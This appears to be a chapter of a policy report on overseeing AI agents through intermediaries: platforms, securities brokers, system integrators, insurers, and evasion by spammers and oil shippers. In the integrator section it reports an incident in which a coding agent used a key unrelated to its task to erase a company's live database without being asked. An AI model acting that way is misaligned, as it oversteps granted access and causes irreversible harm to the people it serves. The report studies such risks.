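One test of a platform's motives is whether it would admit an agent that fixed the stated faults. Amazon's public position suggests it might not. Its spokesperson said that agents should act openly and respect a business's decision about whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. The second condition would let Amazon refuse even a safe agent. By late September it reportedly planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping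 AI agent* (2026).

Businesses often refuse to deal with each other, and a blanket ban is cheaper than testing every agent. But a ban does nothing to make agents safer, because developers can't gain access by improving them. In early 2026, several small shops complained that Amazon itself had listed their products without asking, through Buy for Me, a feature that purchases goods from other companies' websites. Amazon said they could opt out.

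Large platforms do well on most of the five tests for an intermediary. Many purchases pass through them, they can see what happens in an account, and customers can't easily go elsewhere. They do badly on incentives, because a platform with its own assistant gains from excluding rival agents, even safe ones.

### A certificate the platform must accept

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose letting platforms refuse unsafe agents but not safe ones. They define a delegation right as a customer's right to have an automated agent use her account for her. She can withdraw the agent's permission at any time, and the agent can do only what she could do herself. Their economic model compares letting the platform decide whether to admit an agent, letting the customer decide, and requiring the platform to admit any agent that has passed a safety certification.

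The argument starts with how a customer, an agent company and a platform bargain over the value they create together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this value is $120. The customer and the platform could create $60 without the agent, and the platform and the agent company could create $30 without the customer's effort to set up the agent. The model divides the $120 by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

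| | Platform can refuse | Customer has a right to use the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer and agent company without the platform's cooperation | $0 | $24 |
| Platform's share | $55 | $47 |
| Customer's share | $40 | $44 |
| Agent company's share | $25 | $29 |

When the platform can refuse an agent access, the agent company expects to keep less of the value it creates, so it invests less in its agent. Economists call this hold-up. But if the customer decides whether the agent gets access, the agent company doesn't bear all the harm its agent may do to the platform and other people, so it spends too little on safety.

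Zhang and Xu write the expected cost of that harm as

K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i)

where i is the agent company's investment, ρ₀ is the cost with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how well investment reduces it. An agent earns the certificate if K is at or below a published limit. The platform then can't refuse it merely for being automated. It can still refuse an agent that fails.

They illustrate the model with values they chose, including ρ₀ = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 2. In the table below, the cost of harm comes from the formula because the figures in the paper's table don't match it. For certified agents, for example, the paper's table gives 0.020 and the formula gives 0.030. Some of the output figures don't match their formula either, so only the direction of the results deserves much weight.

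| | Platform decides | Customer decides | Certified agents admitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent company's investment | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Expected cost of harm | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Total welfare | 8.78 | 8.99 | 9.86 |
| Shortfall from the ideal | 19.5% | 17.5% | 9.5% |

Certification comes out best, but reduced harm accounts for less than 2% of its welfare gain over platform control. In a version of the model meant to resemble online shopping, better agents contribute $3.73 billion a year to the gain and lower risk contributes $0.05 billion. These amounts depend on assumed values and do not estimate what Amazon or Perplexity might gain. Safety would matter more if the cost of harm were much higher.

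The model also assumes that the same investment improves both an agent's ability and its safety, so a company that makes its agent faster at shopping automatically makes it safer. This explains why harm is slightly lower when the customer decides than when the platform does. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. In another calculation, they assumed that the basic risk was higher and that only 15% of the agent company's investment went into security when the customer decided. Customer control then did better than platform control in 54% of the cases they compared and worse in the rest.

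Setting the limit is difficult too. Certification beats both alternatives only when the limit on K is between 0.022 and 0.047, about 17% of the range tested. If the limit is too strict, agent companies don't apply, and if it is too loose, it changes nothing. Even at the best limit, an agent company would have to invest more than it would choose to, so it might need a subsidy or some other reward. A certifier would have trouble hitting such a narrow range with the tests available, because low error rates are hard to measure.

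The platform, a government agency or independent auditors could run the certification. A platform knows its own systems best, but it could write requirements that only its own assistant meets. A government agency would be more neutral, though probably too slow to keep up with new agents. Zhang and Xu prefer independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents it admits. They would also have each task certified separately, so that an agent approved to compare prices would need further approval to make payments.

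The practical advantage of their rule is that a platform would have to give a reason for each refusal, which somebody else could check. Amazon could block Muse for hiding its identity until Meta fixed that, but could not block it for skipping the personalised pages. Amazon probably wouldn't accept this rule voluntarily.

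## What does the duty of securities brokers to limit automated trading show?

Since 2011, a federal rule has required American securities brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange, whether a person or a program created the orders. Brokers therefore have less freedom than Amazon, which can largely decide which agents to admit and on what terms. The rule is older than today's AI agents, but it is probably the clearest example of a law that makes an intermediary limit what other people's software can do.

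### Programs that traded unchecked

Only registered brokers can be members of an American stock exchange, so other investors have to trade through a broker. Each order carries the broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for the order. By the late 2000s, some brokers were lending their identifier to customers whose programs sent orders straight to the exchange. Traders called this "naked access" when nobody checked the orders on the way. The customer's orders arrived slightly faster, but the broker might not know what the program was doing and had no way to stop it.

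The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the rule in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites an estimate that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in American shares. It gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller accidents had already happened. In September 2008, mistaken orders from a single firm pushed Google's share price down by as much as 93%.

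A customer's runaway program could ruin a broker, so brokers had reason to avoid naked access, and some refused to provide it. But the SEC worried that competition would force them to offer it. Customers who wanted speed could move to a less careful broker, until a rule for all brokers took away that option. Companies that dislike security tests can still move to a cyber insurer that asks fewer questions.

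### One faulty order

The SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to limit how much each customer can trade and to check orders for strange prices, unusual sizes and signs of duplication. Brokers must also block trades that the customer isn't allowed to make. The SEC left the numbers to each broker, because a pension fund and a student need different limits.

Suppose a customer with $50,000 in her account asks an AI agent to buy $10,000 of a stock that trades at $20. The agent should order 500 shares. It confuses dollars with shares and orders 10,000, worth $200,000. With invented settings, the broker's checks would go like this:

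| Check | Broker's setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | The customer may trade this stock | Pass |
| Price | Within 5% of the market price | Pass |
| Size | At most 25,000 shares per order | Pass |
| Duplicates | At most three identical orders a minute | Pass |
| Credit | At most $50,000 in total | Reject |

The credit limit stops the order before it reaches the exchange. No other check caught it, so a customer with a $1 million limit would now own 10,000 shares. If the agent had ordered the right number of shares but kept resending the order, the duplicate check would have stopped it after three purchases. If it had ordered 500 shares of the wrong company, the order would have passed every check.

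The broker has to count orders when the customer enters them, not when the trades go through, because a fast program can send thousands of orders before the first result comes back. It must also keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". The broker can buy the software from an independent firm, but the customer can't supply it or change the settings, because the SEC did not want customers to police themselves. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

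The SEC estimated that complying with the duty would cost 1,375 brokers about $114 million in the first year, or $83,000 each, and almost as much every year after that. Some firms told the SEC that the technology alone would cost them $500,000 a year or more.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, when the rule had been in force for a year, a software error cost the broker Knight Capital over $460 million. Knight handled about 10% of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error in detail.

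When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that program on. When the market opened, orders meant for the new code started the old program on that server. The program split large orders into small ones and should have stopped once it had traded enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without testing the program again, so the program kept sending orders.

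In 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers run the old program too.

Knight checked orders when they first entered its systems, but it had no adequate check at the last step, where the error occurred. It did not compare the orders leaving the servers with the orders coming in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Staff had to notice the problem on a screen that did not show the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight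 had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

At that morning's average rate, Knight's unwanted positions passed $2 million in less than a second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the program within a minute and a half and prevented most of the loss.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what the error cost, so Knight already had a far stronger reason to install a working limit. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, mostly by listing its controls and confirming that they worked as intended. They had not asked what would happen if the order servers malfunctioned. An insurer that asks a retailer whether its agent has a payment cap could similarly get an honest answer that doesn't show whether the cap would hold. The insurer would learn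 more by trying to make a payment above the cap.

### Did the rule reduce errors?

There seems to be no published study of whether the rule reduced the number of erroneous orders. Orders that brokers block leave no public record, so outsiders can't count them.

The nearest evidence is about the cost of trading. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the part of the rule that took effect in November 2011. It found that the checks slowed orders down and drove some strategies that depend on speed out of the market. Firms that offer to buy and sell shares then had more time to update their prices, and trading became cheaper for everyone else. The SEC had expected the rule to make trading more expensive and had accepted this for the sake of safety. The finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to put checks on AI agents, but it doesn't show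 that the checks caught mistakes.

Enforcement records don't show it either. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put the fines in the rule's first decade at about $80 million. They complain that firms had to work out what the rule meant from penalties and scattered guidance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, still finds many faults. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, some firms set limits at unreasonable levels or exempt certain types of order, and others rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

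Exchanges cancel some trades that are clearly mistakes, so researchers could compare cancellations before and after 2011. They would have to separate the rule's effect from the effect of the price limits that exchanges introduced in the same period. For now, the case for the rule rests mostly on reasoning about how it works. A computer that rejects orders above $50,000 will stop an order for $200,000 if somebody has set the limit sensibly and connected it to the right system.

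### AI agents with brokerage accounts

In 2026, several brokers began to let ordinary customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, tested the connections with real money and found official ones at seven of 14 American brokers. Agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. The brokers give agents very different amounts of autonomy, as of early November:

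| Broker | Who approves an order? | Main limits on the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interactive Brokers | The customer, unless she qualifies for autonomous trading | Autonomous agents trade only with cash in a separate partition |
| TradeStation | The customer, every time | No published caps |
| Webull | The customer, or nobody if the agent connects through software on her own computer | The local software starts with caps of $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order |
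| tastytrade | Nobody, if the agent runs unattended | A trial run of each order; $50,000 cap by default |
| Robinhood | Nobody, unless the customer turns approvals on | A separate account, but no cap per order |
| Moomoo | The customer chooses | No separate account |
| Public | The customer approves a strategy once | No caps that the customer can set |

Brokers elsewhere also differ in how much access they give AI assistants. Fortune (2026) reported that Scalable Capital in Munich opened its accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August, and told Reuters it was the first bank in Europe to do so with major assistants. IG Australia lets an AI assistant look at an account but not trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*.

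Interactive Brokers requires a customer to approve at least ten of an agent's trades, each worth $100 or more, over two weeks before the agent can trade alone. Tying autonomy to experience is sensible, but ten trades are very little evidence. An agent that got all ten right could still get one in four wrong over time. The requirement may be more useful for teaching customers how their agents behave.

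At tastytrade, the agent has to test each order before placing it. It then receives a code that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order, so it can't test an order for one share and then place one for a thousand. But the agent can request and use the code without asking anyone, and tastytrade says the code is not human approval.

Robinhood's separate account is a simpler protection because the agent can trade only with the money in it. Quartz (2026) reported that Robinhood also notifies the customer of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time. But Robinhood (2026) says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" customers' agents, and that customers assume all risk for the orders.

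Whichever broker sends such an order to an exchange must still run the checks in the market access rule, but the SEC wrote those checks mainly to protect brokers and markets. If an agent puts a customer's whole $50,000 into one terrible stock, the order stays within her credit limit and the broker loses nothing.

### What the regulators have said

FINRA has described the risks of AI agents without adding any rules. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a FINRA executive, warns that agents may exceed the authority users meant to give them and that their decisions can be hard to trace. Ruppert was writing about agents that brokers themselves use, and says existing rules continue to apply.

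Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. The broker's responsibility is clear enough when it supplies the agent, but less clear when the customer brings her own and the broker only provides the connection. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, asked Atkins for the SEC's views on agentic trading. According to the Office of Rep. Foster, they asked about the legal responsibilities of brokers and AI developers, and whether Congress needs to act. The SEC's list of planned rules in July included nothing specific to trading by agents.

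The letter also mentions a danger that limits on individual customers don't address. Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* explains that agents trained on similar data might all make the same trade at once. If 50,000 agents each sold $5,000 of the same stock in one morning, they would sell $250 million in total without any of them breaking a limit.

### Limits that need no judgment of the agent

Share orders are unusually easy to check because they have a standard form and the market provides a price to compare them with. A computer can therefore reject a bad order without knowing why anyone placed it.

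This is also the weakness of such checks, because an order can pass them and still be a poor choice. Inskip asked Claude to plan an options trade on an oil fund she expected to reach $140 within two weeks. Claude recommended options that expired a week later than the alternative, partly because the extra week cost almost nothing. But if the fund had reached $140 just before the earlier options expired, they would have been worth about $8.30 and the later ones about $6.30. Claude's order was small and close to the market price, so no check on size or price would have stopped it.

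Still, a hard limit is much easier to verify than a safety certificate. Proving a very low error rate takes tens of thousands of trials, while an insurer can verify a daily cap just by checking that the payment system rejects any payment that would exceed it. The cap also holds if a criminal has hijacked the agent.

The same approach could work for other actions that somebody can count or price. For the retailer, the limits might look like this:

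| Agent's action | Possible hard limit | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paying invoices | At most 2% above the price on the purchase order; each invoice number only once | A forger copies a real order |
| Changing prices on the website | At most 10% a day | The agent cuts every price by 10% |
| Emailing customers | 50 emails an hour | One email promises a refund to everyone |
| Deleting records | 20 a day | The agent deletes the one record a court has asked for |

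The limits work best when the harm grows with the number or size of the actions. Twenty wrong payments usually cost more than one, so a cap on payments also caps the loss. But an agent that publishes the customer database does the harm in a single action. For actions like that, the retailer would have to deny the agent access or have someone approve each use.

Limits also have to apply to the agent's total across every route it can take. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million credit limit trades on five exchanges. The broker can limit the customer to $200,000 on each exchange, but it can't allow $1 million on each. If the retailer's agent can pay suppliers by bank transfer and by card, two separate caps of $50,000 a day would let it spend $100,000.

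A limit low enough to catch most mistakes will also block some legitimate actions. Brokers partly handle this with "soft blocks", which hold an unusual order until an employee releases it. FINRA recommends that the employee record a reason and that a supervisor review those reasons later. The same method could work for the retailer's clerk, who would check perhaps ten unusual payments a day instead of 600 ordinary refunds. He would have to give a reason for each payment he released.

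The retailer's bank could offer all of this today. But unlike a broker, it has no general duty to set such limits for customers' agents, and if it set strict ones, the retailer could switch to a bank that didn't.

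## Do system integrators decide how much autonomy companies give agents?

A bank can cap a retailer's payments without knowing anything about the agent that makes them. The system integrator knows much more about the agent, because it connects the agent to the payment system and usually proposes which payments a clerk must approve. The retailer's managers make the final decision, but they will probably accept most of what the integrator proposes, because they hired it to do work that nobody on their staff could do.

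### One project from start to finish

When OpenAI (2026) launched a business that installs AI at other companies, it described a typical project. Engineers first look for the places where AI would be most valuable and choose a few tasks with the customer's managers. They then design, build, test and deploy the system. The retailer's project might go like this:

| Stage | What the integrator does | Effect on autonomy | Who would probably sign |
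| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the task | Compares refunds, supplier payments and other work | Decides whether the agent handles money at all | The managers |
| Connecting data and software | Links the agent to email, order records and the payment system | Sets what the agent can reach | The head of IT |
| Setting permissions and approval steps | Proposes payment limits and the payments that wait for the clerk | Sets what the agent may do alone | The head of finance |
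| Testing | Runs old invoices and forgeries through the agent | Shows whether the limits are sensible | The integrator and the head of finance |
| Handover | Trains the clerk and hands over the administrator's account | Decides who can change the settings | The managers |
| Monitoring | Reads logs and fixes faults, if the retailer pays for this | Lets autonomy rise or fall | Often nobody |

The retailer formally decides on autonomy at the third stage, but a mistake at the second can undo that decision. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login details. It found a digital key to the company's cloud account in a file unrelated to its task and, without being asked, used the key to erase the storage that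 held the live database. If the retailer's integrator leaves the payment system's password where the agent can read it, the agent can pay anyone, whatever the approval settings are.

The managers' signature can also go out of date. Suppose they accept an agent that needs the clerk's approval. Six months later the clerk is on holiday, invoices pile up, and the head of finance switches the approval step off. Nobody tests the agent again, and the integrator may never find out. So the integrator mainly influences how much autonomy the agent starts with, though it can also affect later changes, for example by building the system so that two people must agree before the approval step is switched off.

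### What certified consultants have to know

In February 2026, OpenAI announced partnerships with four consulting firms to bring Frontier, its platform for building and running agents, to large companies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) mainly advise managers on strategy and on reorganising work, while Accenture and Capgemini also connect Frontier to clients' systems and data. Accenture and Capgemini are therefore more likely to set an agent's permissions. All four firms are building teams that will be certified on OpenAI's technology.

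OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the certification covers safety. Its public courses cover some safety topics. OpenAI (2026) says learners plan checkpoints and human review, and work out where an agent needs oversight. But the certificate for these courses shows only that someone completed them, and OpenAI did not present the courses as its partner certification.

Anthropic has published more about its own exams. The training company CloudThat lists the subjects of the basic exam for people who design agent systems:

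| Subject | Share of the exam |
| --- | --- |
| Agentic architecture | 27% |
| Configuring Claude Code | 20% |
| Prompt engineering | 20% |
| Designing tools and connections | 18% |
| Managing context | 15% |

The basic exam mostly tests product knowledge, although questions about architecture or tools could easily involve approval steps. An advanced exam introduced in July covers governance and evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* (2026). More than 36,000 consultants had passed an Anthropic exam by then, presumably nearly all of them the basic one. The exams are supervised, so a pass shows more than attendance.

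These credentials belong to individual people, not to the agent. A consultant may know how to build an approval step and still leave it out because the client doesn't want to pay a clerk to do the approvals.

### Rewards for going live

Integrators earn money by deploying agents, and the AI companies give them more reasons to do so. *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the four firms will help sell Frontier as well as install it. OpenAI (2026) ranks firms in its wider partner programme by sales, technical ability, joint selling and deployment experience.

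Anthropic ranks its partners by certified staff, customers running Claude in production, and published customer endorsements. *Introducing the Services Track and Partner Hub of the Claude Partner Network* (2026) sets the middle tier at 100 certified people, 15 customers and three endorsements. Suppose a firm has 14 customers live and discovers before launch that the fifteenth customer's agent pays forged invoices. Postponing the launch could keep the firm in a lower tier for another six months, because Anthropic normally promotes partners only twice a year.

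However, a deployment counts the same in Anthropic's ranking whether or not a clerk approves the payments, so integrators can earn credit for going live with every safeguard in place. The endorsements should also encourage some care, since a retailer that has just lost $400,000 won't recommend its integrator. But customers tend to give endorsements soon after a successful launch, and a rare, expensive mistake may not happen for years.

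The integrator's fee can create a more direct conflict. Suppose the retailer pays its clerk $20,000 a year to check invoices, which prevents $24,000 of expected losses. The integrator's fee is 20% of the first year's savings in staff time, so it earns $4,000 if it removes the checks. The retailer saves $20,000 in wages but loses another $24,000 to mistakes and pays the fee, leaving it $8,000 worse off. If the fee were based on savings minus added losses, the integrator would earn nothing by removing the checks.

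### When the AI company is the integrator

Several AI companies now do integration work themselves. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a services firm with the investment companies Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says the firm will serve mid-sized companies that lack the staff to build AI systems, and that Anthropic's engineers will work alongside the firm's own. A week later, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it controls, with more than $4 billion and a deal to buy a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reports that a second acquisition in July would bring its total to hundreds of engineers.

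Microsoft announced its Frontier Company in July, with $2.5 billion and 6,000 experts to work inside customers' organisations. Amazon's cloud business had launched a similar $1 billion venture two days earlier (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft launches a $2.5 billion AI deployment business with 6,000 engineers*). Analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) think the Frontier Company is largely a reorganisation of Microsoft's existing consulting units, and say it isn't clear whether the money is new.

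An integrator that belongs to a model provider is a weaker check on that provider's model. If tests show that an OpenAI model can't be trusted with payments, an independent integrator can recommend a competitor's model, which OpenAI's own engineers are unlikely to do. They could still keep the clerk's approval of payments, but they would have to tell the customer that OpenAI's model needs more supervision than the customer hoped. Microsoft has less of this problem because it offers models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, though it still wants customers to use its platform.

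The older consulting firms are not fully independent either. Capgemini and McKinsey have invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company. Accenture works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so it can compare their models fairly freely, but it benefits from these three arrangements only if the client deploys something.

Letting model providers do this work could also improve safety. An Anthropic engineer working inside the retailer can see whether the clerk reviews payments, which Anthropic can't see from outside, and can report a fault in the model directly to the people who train it. A company that both supplied the model and set up the agent would have less excuse for assuming that somebody else had tested it. Whether these advantages outweigh the lost independence probably depends on who pays when the agent fails, which none of the three companies addressed in its announcement.

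The retailer is the sort of customer Anthropic's new firm wants. According to Attewell, this sort of customer also depends most on outside expertise, so the retailer would have trouble noticing if its integrator gave the model too much autonomy.

### Who pays for a bad payment

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and doesn't promise accurate outputs. It generally limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI's business terms have a similar cap, as do those of the model provider Cohere, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

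Suppose the retailer paid Anthropic $30,000 in the past year and its agent sends $400,000 to fake suppliers. The retailer could recover at most $30,000 from Anthropic, and probably nothing, because Anthropic never promised that the agent would recognise a fake supplier. The retailer would bear the remaining loss of at least $370,000, unless its insurer or integrator pays.

The cap has an exception that gives customers some reason to keep human review. If a customer breaks Anthropic's usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic over it, the customer must pay the full cost of Anthropic's defence and any judgment, with no limit. A company that removes the human oversight this policy requires for some consumer uses could owe much more than its annual fees. Anthropic promises to cover customers in return only for intellectual property claims, which doesn't help with a forged invoice.

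These terms bind whoever holds the account. If the integrator runs the agent through its own account, the integrator becomes Anthropic's customer, and the retailer has to rely on its contract with the integrator. Large integrators negotiate these contracts privately, so it is hard to know how often they promise anything about an agent's safety. Consultants commonly promise that their staff will work with reasonable skill and care, and cap their liability at their fees or a multiple of them. To win a claim, the retailer would have to show that a competent integrator would have prevented the loss. That is difficult while there is no agreed way to install a payment agent, but easier if the contract lists the tests the agent must pass.

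Managers inside the retailer may disagree about responsibility too. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, reports that different studies point to the technology chief, the vendor or the board. A signed record of who approved the agent's permissions would settle part of the argument in advance.

### Did consultants make earlier systems safer?

The evidence is thin and consists mostly of well-known failures. In one that closely resembles the retailer's project, Queensland's health department introduced a payroll system in March 2010 with IBM as the main contractor. The system paid thousands of nurses and other staff too much, too little or nothing. A public inquiry reported in 2013 that the people running the project had relaxed the standards the system had to meet in testing. It criticised both IBM and state officials. Queensland sued IBM, but a court ruled in 2015 that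 the state had given up its claims in an earlier settlement.

In 2017 the security company UpGuard found that Accenture had left four cloud storage servers, which held passwords and secret keys, open to anyone on the internet. An integrator that keeps the keys to many clients' systems can expose all those clients with one mistake.

Such cases are a biased sample, because a payroll system that works doesn't prompt an inquiry. An integrator that has installed fifty payment systems has probably seen faults that a retailer installing its first would miss. There seems to be no good study comparing similar companies that did and didn't hire an integrator. Such a study would be difficult to do well, because companies tend to hire integrators for their hardest projects.

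### What a client can put in the contract

The Queensland case suggests fixing the tests, and who may relax them, before anyone is in a hurry to go live. A client could also ask for a permission record, which lists what the agent may do alone and why. For the retailer it might begin like this:

| Action | Agent's limit | Evidence for the limit | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay a known supplier | $500 per invoice; the clerk approves the rest | Three months of supervised payments | Two managers, after a new test |
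| Refund a customer | $100 per order; the clerk approves the rest | A trial on 1,000 old claims | Two managers, after a new test |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Never | None needed | Nobody without a new contract |

The clerk's own decisions can provide much of the evidence. In three months he would check about 5,000 invoices. If he can spot every mistake and finds none, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below about 1 in 1,670. If he can spot only 60% of mistakes and finds none, the retailer can be equally confident only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the agent could make 20 mistakes a year, which would cost $400,000 at $20,000 each.

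That is far too much risk for removing the clerk altogether, but it may be acceptable for small invoices. Suppose half of the 20,000 invoices are for less than $500 and average $200. Even if 1 in 1,000 of these went wrong, the retailer would lose about $2,000 a year and save $10,000 of the clerk's time. The integrator should also include some forged invoices in the clerk's work, because a clerk who approves everything without reading it would also produce a perfect record.

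An insurer could ask for the permission record before covering the agent and require the retailer to report any change. The company that insures the integrator against claims for bad work could require a record for every project, so the requirement would reach all the integrator's clients. It has good reason to do this, since one integrator may repeat the same mistake at fifty companies.

Public buyers have more bargaining power than a chain of forty shops. A health department could refuse to pay the final instalment until the agent passes its tests. It could also hire a separate firm to run the tests, especially if the integrator belongs to the company that makes the model. If the department published the contract, the chain could copy the clauses.

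## Which AI deployments would requirements on intermediaries miss?

A company can avoid an integrator's conditions by building the agent itself, and an insurer's by going without cover. There seem to be no figures yet on how many companies would do either to keep an AI agent running. But researchers have measured how spammers coped when they lost their bank accounts, and there is evidence from the oil trade of what shipowners did when they lost their insurers. Spammers and sanctioned oil sellers are more determined than most retailers, so these cases probably show evasion near its worst.

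### Spammers and their banks

Spam makes money only if somebody buys what it advertises. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed such sales from the email to the delivery. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites, and bought drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. For 76 purchases, they could identify the bank that took the payment for the seller.

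Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam that advertised them. Sellers could quickly replace most other things they needed. A web address could cost less than a dollar, and thousands of companies would host a site. A new bank account took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. Only one new bank appeared in another four months of purchases. However, hardly anyone was trying to close the accounts at the time, so this didn't show how sellers would respond to a serious effort to do so.

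Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases, tracing the sellers' accounts and complaining to the card networks. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs through 429 successful orders over two years and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. Banks hold back part of a risky customer's revenue to cover refunds, so a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

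The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order from the same program after an account went out of use.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint, drugs (32 accounts) | Complaint, software (16 accounts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeded at the same bank | 36% | 9% | 13% |
| Succeeded at another bank | 45% | 78% | 50% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 13% | 38% |

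Complaints drove the drug sellers to new banks but didn't stop them. They failed slightly less often after a complaint than sellers in general did after losing an account without one. Software sellers failed more often, but the sample was very small, at 16 accounts. McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it targeted every program and pursued each new account, so even banks used to risky customers didn't want them. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programs had closed, although two had kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products.

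The drug business was larger and more profitable, and the complaints against it were less thorough. Some sellers switched from Viagra to its generic equivalent to give the brand's owner less to complain about. Others disguised their payments with false codes. In 2010 close to 90% of drug payments carried the correct code for a pharmacy, but by the last two months of the study about 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery store. Some programs asked new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, but this kept out real buyers too. One marketer reported that only about 10% of orders still went through.

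An AI agent has a simpler disguise, because it can log in as its user.

### Tankers without their usual insurers

Oil tankers depended on an even smaller group of intermediaries. Insurance Journal's *China P&I Club to Stop Indemnity Coverage for Tankers with Iran Oil* (2012) reports that one association of customer-owned insurers covered 95% of the world's tankers against pollution and injury claims. A tanker needed about $1 billion of cover, which a Chinese industry official said no single insurer could handle, so the association's members shared large losses and bought reinsurance together. According to UK P&I Club's *EU decision extends sanctions against Iran*, these arrangements fell under EU rules. The EU's ban on insuring tankers carrying Iranian oil, which applied from July 2012, therefore also affected shipowners far from Europe.

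Iran's oil exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.5 million in 2012. The US Energy Information Administration's *Sanctions reduced Iran's oil exports and revenues in 2012* (2013) calls the insurance sanctions "particularly effective". But the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, and other sanctions cut Iran off from Western finance, so the insurance sanctions account for only part of the fall.

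Iran's biggest customers found ways around the ban within two months, as Insurance Journal reported that August. China and South Korea asked Iran to deliver the oil in its own tankers, which made Tehran responsible for the insurance. Japan's government offered guarantees of up to $7.6 billion. India let its state insurers provide $50 million of cover, a twentieth of the usual amount. Even West P&I, a Western insurer, advised members who could still lawfully carry the oil to look for other insurers or state guarantees (*Iran Sanctions*, 2012). By November shipowners were relying on new and untested insurers, and people feared that governments would have to pay for a spill (Saul and Neligan, *Iran Oil Liability Fears Grow as Insurance Ban Bites*, 2012).

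Russia has bypassed Western insurers on a larger scale since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Western measure was milder this time, because it let insurers and shipping companies handle Russian oil sold below a price cap. Russia came to rely on a "shadow fleet" of old tankers with obscure owners. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate of about 1,000 such tankers, or 15–20% of the global tanker fleet. In May 2026 shadow tankers carried 70% of Russia's seaborne crude, according to KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). At least 44 of the tankers had cover from one of three Russian insurers.

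The evasion cost Russia money but did not stop the trade. Crude exports were 6% above their pre-invasion level, although revenue was lower because Russia had to offer discounts, according to a study described in Free Malaysia Today's *Despite 2025 drop, Russian oil exports still exceed pre-war levels, report shows* (2026). The fleet is also limited in size. When Russia had extra crude to sell in June 2026, it needed more Western ships and insurers, as S&P Global's *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (2026) reports.

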